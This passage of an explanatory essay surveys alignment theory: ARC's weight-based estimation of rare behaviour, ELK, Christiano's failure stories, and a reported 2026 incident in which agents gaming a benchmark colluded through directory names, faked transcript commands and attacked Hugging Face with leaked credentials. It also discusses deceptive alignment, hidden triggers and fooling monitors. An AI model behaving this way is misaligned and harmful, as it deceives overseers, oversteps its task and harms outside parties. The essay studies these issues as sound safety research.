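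Both theories make exact predictions for systems deliberately simplified so they can be solved. Computational mechanics has gone further, because it predicted detailed patterns that researchers then found in trained transformers, and even in large language models given artificial text. Researchers have mostly used singular learning theory in language models to detect changes and then explain them. *Patterning* (2026) could lead to stronger tests. It targets the coefficient to influence which of several equally accurate algorithms a network learns, so a theorist has to specify the outcome before training.

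### From structure to safety

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues that confirmed claims about structure can make AI safer. He compares AI to the early steam engine, which people could not run without disasters until they understood it scientifically. He hopes that a theory relating training data to internal structure will help people interpret finished models and align new ones. In AXRP's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), one of the theory's leading advocates also discusses what it could do for alignment. UK AISI's Alignment Project has funded the research on belief states in language models, with money from OpenAI.

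Deceptive alignment illustrates the argument most clearly. A deceptively aligned model has other goals but behaves well in training because it models the training process. An honest model could have the same training loss, so behavioural tests might not distinguish the two. If they compute their answers differently, a theory of internal structure might distinguish them. It could also help developers choose data that make an honest model more likely to form.

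A theory that predicts a preference for simpler solutions is reassuring only if the honest solution is the simpler one, and nobody has measured the coefficients of an honest and a deceptive version of the same capable model. The preference would also have to persist through gradient descent and later training on a proxy reward.

Belief states might reveal what a model has inferred about its situation. If text from tests differs from text in ordinary use, tracking which kind it is reading can help a model predict, and a linear map might recover the probability the model assigns to each kind. But a model that correctly infers that it is being tested might ignore the fact or exploit it, and computational mechanics concerns what information prediction requires, not how an agent will use it. Safety also depends heavily on behaviour in new situations, and even for prediction, *Small transformers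 track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory alone does not determine how a network generalizes to sequences held out of training.

Ji and colleagues have in mind the more modest use of monitoring a network during training. Measuring all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints would give 22,176 measurements, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 220 false alarms. Ji and colleagues say that the geometry alone cannot show which computation a change reflects, so a developer would have to investigate each alarm by other means, such as interventions or the methods for estimating a network's behaviour from its weights.

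## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

A developer can use Ji and colleagues' measurements to detect that part of a network has changed, but not to estimate how often the network will do something harmful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded after his work on debate, wants to calculate that frequency from the weights, without ever having to observe the harmful behaviour. Since 2025 ARC has judged its methods by whether they are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. This standard is demanding for a theory group because anyone with a computer can check whether a particular method meets it.

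### Why samples may not be enough

Suppose a developer runs a model a million times and sees no catastrophe. She can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, there could still be about 3,000 catastrophes a day, and the rate may rise when the inputs differ from those she tested.

A deceptively aligned model makes this worse. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. It behaves perfectly until it finds them, then does something completely different. To catch this by testing, the developer would have to write an input that the model classifies as coming from 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, because an intelligent model could detect other inconsistencies.

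Cryptography provides a harder case. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 64 zero bits, a tester trying random inputs would need about 18 billion billion attempts to trigger the misbehaviour. Someone who could read the weights might see this condition without knowing any input that meets it.

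Hilton's plan makes the developer's job easier because she only has to specify a distribution of articles broad enough to include a convincing one from 2032, for example by randomizing the president's name and other details. An estimator might find three internal checks that must all pass before the model misbehaves. If the checks are independent and each passes one time in a million, the probability of misbehaviour is 10⁻¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses this arithmetic to show how knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing all three checks pass at once takes about 10¹⁸. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour.

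### Heuristic arguments and the first tests

The calculation treats the three checks as independent. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general theory of arguments like this, which they called heuristic arguments. Mathematicians use them informally. Near a billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime in about one case in 430, which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same argument suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, which is false because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A good theory would therefore start by presuming independence and revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection.

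ARC's underlying belief is that striking patterns have reasons. If a network's behaviour is very different from the estimate a simple heuristic argument gives, some structure in the network must explain the difference, and somebody could in principle write the explanation down. The explanation might be as large as the network, and it need not make sense to a person because an algorithm would read it.

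In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested some early methods on transformers with one to four layers. They drew each input token independently and defined the "catastrophe" as the model giving its highest probability to a particular next token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and gave each method roughly enough computation for 100,000 runs of the model.

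Their best method based on the model's internals split the last hidden layer's activations into two parts and recombined the parts from different samples, so a thousand samples gave a million combinations. It assumed the two parts were independent. It beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Hilton concluded that black-box methods performed better. His own method used only the last layer, so the test showed little about what a fuller analysis of the weights could do. ARC then turned to simpler networks that it could study mathematically.

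### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no particular standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. ARC then adopted the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about any network with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

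- the estimator takes at most about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
- the estimator is mechanistic.

An explanation of limited length can't contain the average for every context, so it has to describe something about how the network works. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could just contain the answer.

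ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its usual rule is never to assume that unseen outputs resemble observed ones, so good behaviour in a hundred tests is evidence only about those tests. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, which allows 1,048,576 possible inputs, and we have a simple argument for expecting an average output of zero. We try 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it changes its estimate only for the inputs it has checked. If the network outputs 1 on every input, there should be an explanation, and the estimator will return 1 once it has that explanation.

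The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because some networks contain so much randomness that no estimator could do much better. ARC hopes that an estimator that at least matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. Proving the conjecture would not establish that it will.

If ARC can't match sampling on some kind of network, that also wouldn't refute the whole principle, because a suitable estimator may exist that nobody has found. A version that ARC calls "train and explain" is closer to what a developer could use. It requires an algorithm that builds the explanation alongside training, using at most a constant multiple of the compute that training takes. ARC considers even doubling the total compute well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

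### Cumulant propagation on a small network

ARC's main algorithm passes a description of a probability distribution through the network, one layer at a time. An example is a network with two inputs whose units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged.

1. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Each goes through a ReLU. The result has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341.
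3. The next unit subtracts the second result from the first. The means cancel and the variances add up, so the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682.
4. This unit then applies its own ReLU. If the difference were normally distributed, the average output would be √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329.

The exact answer is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is 17 per cent too high. The difference isn't normally distributed, because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative.

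Cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a normal one. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, the third reflects lopsidedness and the fourth reflects the weight of the tails. For a normal distribution, all cumulants after the second are zero. In the example, the third is zero by symmetry and the fourth, κ₄, is 0.559. The fourth-order correction subtracts κ₄/(24s³√(2π)), which is 0.017, where s is the standard deviation. This lowers the estimate to 0.313 and removes about a third of the error.

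A unit in a wide network adds up hundreds of inputs instead of two. By the central limit theorem, these sums are usually much closer to normal, so the first estimate is better and the corrections improve it faster. The units also share inputs, so the algorithm has to track covariances between pairs of units and joint cumulants of three or more. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 16.8 million third-order ones. The user picks the highest order to track, K. A higher K takes more computation but usually gives a better answer if the network is wide enough.

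### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the language model tests.) They drew the weights at random and did not train the network. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs.

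Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², and each run through layers of n units takes on the order of n² operations. The total is therefore on the order of n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only on the order of n/ε². For a width of 1,000 and a squared error of one millionth, that is a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an ε² at most of order 1/n². The error is an average over random weights.

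They also ran experiments with ReLU, which is not a polynomial, and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and in some cases the algorithm reached the same error with under a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better once K reached 4.

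The analysis implied that the squared error should fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ, and in the experiments it did at large widths. The analysis also led the researchers to make two adjustments. They handled separately those cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, because the usual approximation is poor for these, and they tracked one extra number when K is odd. They predicted that without these two adjustments the error would stop falling as networks got wider, and the experiments confirmed this.

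For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average output is a probability. Estimating a probability from N samples is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N. Sampling usually finds no cases, and when it finds one, its estimate is far too high. At a probability of 1/(100N), its typical error is ten times the probability itself. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, ARC's algorithm had a typical error of under 30 per cent of the probability at that level, which for this N is about two in a million. It remained more accurate than all the alternatives tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

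In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, Hilton and his co-workers acknowledge that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware. The operation counts also leave out redundant work that the current code does but better code could avoid. The methods work less well on deeper networks, and they depend on the weights being random.

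Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If K is 3, going from four layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this limit by 512.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to do better, in a contest it ran with the competition site AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of random MLPs and estimated their average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

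The first phase, with $50,000 in prizes, used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entrant skye_nygaard (2026) described running every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, chosen without looking at the weights, and reported that this scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

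*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is another participant's unofficial survey of the published entries, made with help from a language model. It describes one mechanistic entry that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent at the last layer. The entry's error was still about eight times the error from using a fixed set of inputs.

These results show that at this depth, the known mechanistic methods lost to better ways of choosing inputs. They don't refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithms, not those people could write in a few weeks. Choosing inputs better can raise an entry's score in a contest judged on accuracy, but it doesn't help with a deceptive model, because a well-spaced set of inputs can miss a rare trigger just as a random set can.

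For the second phase, with another $100,000 in prizes and a deadline of 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Their ratio of depth to width is 1 to 64, the same as in ARC's four-layer experiments. Real models can have even lower ratios. GPT-3 had 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128, though each of its layers is more complicated than an MLP layer. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that combined the two approaches, giving covariance propagation a weight of three quarters and sampling one quarter.

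### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

Nobody has defined "mechanistic", which is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one because ARC can't ask an AI system to search for estimators with an undefined property. ARC therefore looked for a formal substitute. With random sampling, the squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of the squared errors for one sample, two samples and so on is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum stays finite. If so, researchers could look for estimators with a finite sum and hope that they are mechanistic.

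The conjecture held for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, about six months into ARC's work and just before ARC was due to publish. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report verifying the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It disproves a version of the conjecture in which only looking up information counts as work, and makes the main version very likely false.

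This does not refute the matching sampling principle, since a method can fail to beat sampling and still match it. Hilton and colleagues call it only weak evidence against the principle. But it rules out one way of making the principle precise. That approach was already flawed, because using well-spaced inputs often meets the stricter standard without being mechanistic. The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now consider this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

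### What ARC still lacks

ARC has begun to study trained networks. In 2025 it looked at networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable there, because training can make high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC's estimator is instead given tables describing the learned function, and uses them to calculate the cumulants of the network's output as an infinite sum. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared to the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

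In June 2026, one researcher wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that, in his opinion, ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator must use structure that somebody points out to it. He thought good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This is more useful than what most researchers say about their own programmes, though he set no deadline.

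He also explained why ARC wants to watch training instead of analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, nobody could efficiently recover it from the finished weights. Recording each piece of structure as it forms might avoid the problem. If he is right, an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights may be unable to use ARC's methods.

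Real data are also harder to handle, because nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot, but the inputs in ARC's experiments follow a known one. In the simplest case where the distribution isn't fully known, the inputs are normally distributed with an unknown mean, which ARC can estimate from samples before calculating the rest. ARC had spent little time on harder cases.

The last gap is mechanistic anomaly detection, noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might get a high score by tampering with the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR. Nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and the ARC researcher wrote that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. Without it, ARC would have to rely on a separate "catastrophe detector" to judge outputs, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it.

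### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its plans and wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, which ARC announced on its website. His central worry was about facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and an explanation of its success has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation might also include "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", which could conceal deception.

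He also doubted that ARC could decide what to spend its effort on, since an explanation of limited size can't cover everything in a network. Training leads a network to store what improves its predictions, but it's unclear what would make an explanation cover a hidden plan that has never affected the training score. A third objection concerned models that hire people or build other AI systems. To explain why such a model succeeds, we would have to assume that its helpers pursue the goals it gives them, which is the kind of assumption ARC wants to avoid.

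*A Mike's-Eye View*, written by an ARC researcher in 2026, answers these points. ARC no longer accepts brute facts about computation. If a chess program wins less often after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to derive this from the rules and the two players' programs, at least as accurately as by playing out games. The estimator may use samples only to learn facts about the outside world, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. *A Mike's-Eye View* adds that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way.

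On the second objection, ARC now wants a single explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network and built up during training. The estimator would work out unimportant details when time allows. On the third, ARC makes no promise, because an aligned model might build a misaligned successor, just as people might.

These answers make the plan clearer and, as the ARC researcher acknowledged, more ambitious. ARC must now explain all the facts about a network, though it once thought it might leave some unexplained. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

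### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training. Without the inductive step, an explanation of random networks proves nothing about trained ones.

The present method may not carry over to trained networks, because it relies on high-order cumulants being small. They usually are in random networks, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose a layer contains nine signals, each independently on half the time, and training creates a tenth that is on exactly when an even number of the others are. Any nine of the ten signals are independent, so an estimator that tracks joint cumulants of up to nine signals would miss the connection, which appears only in the tenth-order cumulant. A layer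 of 256 units has about 10²⁴ cumulants of that order, so the estimator can't check them all and would need outside information about which one matters. A hidden trigger that depends on many details at once could have this form.

The first theory of infinitely wide networks had a similar weakness, since it described networks that stay close to their random starting point and learn no features. Wu and colleagues went slightly beyond random weights by using their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates get worse as the weights become less random.

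The result on random networks still shows that, for at least one large class of networks, calculating behaviour from the weights can compete with running the network. Before this result, one could reasonably have thought that a network's behaviour was too irregular for that. The calculation has the greatest advantage for rare events, which matter most for safety.

An experimenter could measure how long the estimator's advantage over sampling lasts during training by training a small MLP on normally distributed inputs, saving it at many points, and comparing the two methods at each. If the advantage disappeared within the first few steps, results for random networks would be a poor guide to trained ones. A harder test would be to train in a rare trigger and give the estimator only what an automatic observer had recorded during training. The experimenter would know the trigger, so she could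 calculate its true frequency and check the estimate even if no sample contained the trigger.

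## What can be concluded about systems that do not yet exist

An experimenter can plant a trigger in a small network and check whether ARC's estimator finds it, but the networks that worry ARC most do not exist yet. To draw conclusions about those networks, researchers can look for flaws in a plan by reasoning alone, as Altair and other theorists who do no experiments must. They can also study present models and argue that the results will carry over. Physicists have had to reason similarly about strings and black holes, and philosophers have examined how much such reasoning can establish.

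### Christiano's search for failure stories

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes how he evaluates training methods for future systems. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether most methods would prevent this depends on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He looks for a method that would work whatever the answers turn out to be, and that developers could use without falling behind their competitors.

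He works in a loop:

1. Propose a training algorithm.
2. Look for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model or can't compete with less careful methods.
3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story holds up, change the algorithm or find another. If nobody can think of a story, make the algorithm more precise and look again. An algorithm that still survives is worth building.

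The story doesn't have to be likely. In one example, an AI system plans its actions, and people rate predicted videos of the results. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows fake footage that looks good to the raters. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but he saw nothing impossible in it, so he kept looking for a better algorithm.

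Adding detail sometimes rules a story out. In another of his stories, a network predicted events by simulating the world atom by atom. He realised that this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the problem the story described arose again in a version where the network used a less detailed model that was still alien to people.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. If one were found, he expected convincing arguments for its safety and some years of failed attempts to break them, but not a proof. Experimenters would still have to measure, for example, whether the safe method needs 1 per cent more resources than the ordinary one or a hundred times as many.

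### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, presents the method as a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who constructs counterexamples. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose video looks best. The video would look fine even if a thief had taken the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens. The predictor might represent the theft internally, but people would see only the video.

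The builder's simplest proposal is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activations. People supply the right answers in cases they fully understand, and hope that the reporter's answers will also be truthful in other cases.

The breaker replies by describing two possible reporters. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents into human terms. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the "human simulator" as working out what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on every training question, because people labelled only cases they could judge correctly. When the photograph is over the lens, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Both have the same training error, so the training data give no reason to expect the honest reporter, the translator, over the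 simulator. ARC considered the core difficulty to be mapping an AI system's model of the world onto a human's.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, though none solved the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals based on the fact that different events can produce the same video. The human simulator gives the same answer whichever event produced the video, while the translator's answer varies with the event. A developer might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by randomizing its answers, without being more truthful.

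ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a later attempt to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to stay there.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

The human simulator doesn't have to be built to show that training on questions people can answer does not guarantee an honest reporter. Its possibility is enough. But this doesn't show that gradient descent would produce a human simulator, because that depends on which reporter is easier to learn. A method that rejects training strategies because of such counterexamples may therefore reject some that would have worked.

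It also depends on what counts as plausible. One could object to any proposal by saying that training might produce patterns of thought nobody intended. Christiano wants a more specific story about what the network learns and how this leads to disaster, but he concedes that the problem is imprecisely stated. Two careful researchers could disagree about whether a story refutes a proposal, which seldom happens with a counterexample in mathematics.

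A search that finds no fatal flaw in a proposal is stronger evidence for the proposal if the searchers rarely miss flaws. Suppose a proposal starts with a 10 per cent chance of being free of fatal flaws. If the searchers would miss a flaw half the time, finding none raises that chance to only 18 per cent. If they would miss one time in twenty, it rises to 69 per cent. Organisers could estimate the miss rate by handing out proposals with flaws that only they knew about, but the estimate would not cover kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of. The record so far suggests caution, because serious problems have sometimes emerged late. Obfuscated arguments became a pressing problem for debate only when people played the game, and ARC worked for about six months on its stronger conjecture about estimators before an AI system refuted it.

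The philosopher Richard Dawid has defended a similar inference in physics. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), he argued that physicists can have good reason to trust string theory without testing it directly, partly because they have looked hard for alternatives and found none. He later proved with Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger that, under certain assumptions, failing to find alternatives raises the probability of a theory. An unsuccessful search suggests that few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely the known theory is to be right.

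The main objection is that the search may have failed because the problem is hard or the searchers lack imagination. Kyle Stanford has documented cases where scientists failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Dawid and his co-authors accept that the strength of the inference depends on how hard we think the problem is. Dawid also relies on track record, since earlier theories in particle physics that seemed to have no alternative later passed experimental tests. Alignment has no such record, because nobody has taken a proposal that survived this kind of search and applied it to a system more capable than its designers.

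### Stand-ins for black holes

Physicists have also experimented on a substitute. In 1974 Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint heat. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the temperature would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, too faint to detect against the 2.7-degree radiation that fills space. William Unruh pointed out in 1981 that sound in a moving fluid obeys equations of the same form as light near a black hole. Sound waves cannot travel back upstream past the boundary where the fluid starts to flow faster than sound, and this boundary should emit a faint hiss corresponding to Hawking's radiation. Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this hiss in a cloud of ultracold atoms in 2016, and in 2019 his group measured a temperature that agreed with the prediction.

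Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017) that experiments on fluids can be evidence about real black holes. Hawking's derivation of black hole radiation might fail because of unknown physics at very small scales. The fluid equations also fail at small scales, because the fluid consists of atoms. Theorists argue that the radiation hardly depends on such details in either case. If the fluid still emits the radiation, this supports those arguments and, through them, the prediction for black holes.

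Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich object that this is circular. The experiment is evidence about black holes only if the fluid's equations also describe them well enough, which is what physicists wanted to find out. In the terms used here, the experiment tests the conclusion in the fluid but not the bridge assumption for black holes.

Alignment researchers use stand-ins too. They may train a fault into a weak model to represent a capable model that develops the fault by itself, or use a small model evaluating a larger one to represent a person evaluating a superhuman system. Physicists who use a fluid to study black holes at least have matching equations for the two, and an argument about which details don't matter. No one has equations for a model's goals, so when researchers apply a result about deception from the stand-in to the more capable system, their argument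 is usually only that the two seem alike.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap between present and future systems is unusually dangerous. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their 2025 book, they distinguish the time before AI systems could kill everyone from the time after. In the first period, developers can test a method many times because they survive its failures, but the method has to keep working in the second, when the first serious failure could kill everyone.

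Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting a powerful AI because it behaved well in earlier tests to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick a weak model into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model gullible enough to believe this differs from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it in detail. To infer the behaviour of one from the other, researchers need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and they can't fully test that theory beforehand.

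Newtonian mechanics is an example of an excellent theory that breaks down in new conditions. For an object moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the true kinetic energy. One of the few early warnings was that Mercury's orbit drifted about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted.

Some researchers add that the worst failures do not show up early. Suppose a model tampers with its records only when it thinks it has at least a 90 per cent chance of getting away with it. Weaker models never reach that level of confidence, so their tampering rate is zero, and extrapolating from them predicts zero for the next model too. If developers see a fault and train against it, the model may only learn to hide it, which was METR's worry about cheating.

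The usual reply is that capability grows in steps, so developers can make predictions from one model, test them on a slightly stronger one and correct their mistakes. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, but Apollo 10 had already flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. On this view, developers should keep the steps small and build defences that limit the damage from each failure.

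The value of small steps depends on whether people can see failures and recover from them. A method with a 90 per cent chance of carrying over from each generation to the next has only a 35 per cent chance of carrying over ten times in a row. A failure along the way means delay and extra work if people can see and repair it, but if they can't, ten small steps may be no safer than a single large one. Some developers hope to have each generation of models help align the next, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists evaluation failures, scheming and lack of time among the ways this could go wrong.

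Defenders of experiment also point out that extrapolating from theory is no safer than extrapolating from experiments. Theorists take their assumptions from a world without superhuman AI, just as experimenters take their data from it. The Newtonian example counts as much against theory as against experiment, since engineers who trusted the theory would have lost the cargo.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the engineers about whether good behaviour would persist as models improve, and to justify their positions both sides need a theory of which properties persist. Such theories are possible, since μP specifies which training settings should stay the same as a network widens, and engineers have checked this over a large range of sizes. Nobody has a comparable theory for honesty or obedience to instructions. To build one, researchers would have to name a measurable quantity, give a reason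 for it to stay constant, and check it on several generations of models before relying on it for the next.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent breaks into a program through a specified weakness and retrieves a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what happened.

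OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but an agent with an impossible task found that it could create directories in a shared software store, and it wrote requests for help in the directory names. About 1,200 agents eventually used these names as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

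Hundreds of agents tried to fool the scorer they imagined. Some built easier versions of the target programs, and others learned to fake commands in their own transcripts. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using credentials that one agent had found exposed on the internet. They then ran their own code on its servers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the early explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were primarily trying to learn how the scorer worked.

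Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved and often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. On LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised these terms, and one argued that nobody should call such an inquiry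 independent.

### Which theories the incident bears on

None of the theorems discussed here gave a probability for an event like this, so the event could not have refuted any of them. However, it is relevant to several of their assumptions.

The agents sought credentials, internet access and administrator rights, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected of agents with many different goals. An AI system tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 of them, though Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags carefully. But the agents had nearly the same goal, as in Palisade's experiments, so the incident doesn't test theorems about how many goals would lead agents to behave this way.

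Some agents also took risks that could have ended their own runs. "Recruiters" persuaded agents with little computing budget left to try experiments that might crash them, and one test subject was told to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". This is odd for an agent that values its own survival, but it makes sense if we treat the whole group as the agent. Anyone applying a theorem about shutdown to such a group must first decide whether the agent is the individual or the group.

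The theory of proxy rewards does better, since it implies that models should cheat mostly on tasks they can rarely solve honestly. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But these agents were optimizing against a scorer that didn't exist, so a theory of their behaviour would have to include their false beliefs about it.

Debate sets copies of a model against each other, but these agents cooperated without any reward for doing so. They shared discoveries freely, including ones that didn't help with their own tasks, and rarely considered reporting one another. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their cooperation. They had not been trained as opponents, so the incident does not show that debate would fail, but it is a reason to test whether trained debaters would collude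 if they found a way to communicate.

Christiano's story about hacked cameras also seems less exotic now. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked commands. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes investigators found were small and obvious, and the agents discussed the technique in their reasoning. Eliciting latent knowledge is about the harder case in which people cannot tell that the record is false.

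Cotra helped write the 2021 report on that problem but still misjudged the incident before she investigated it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she got wrong: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, their goals, their willingness to help one another and their efforts to manipulate logs. A LessWrong reader said that people had long predicted such an event in outline but not in detail. Defences depend on those details, because a developer who expected single agents to cheat might have monitored each transcript separately and missed what the group was doing.

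### What has changed by late 2026

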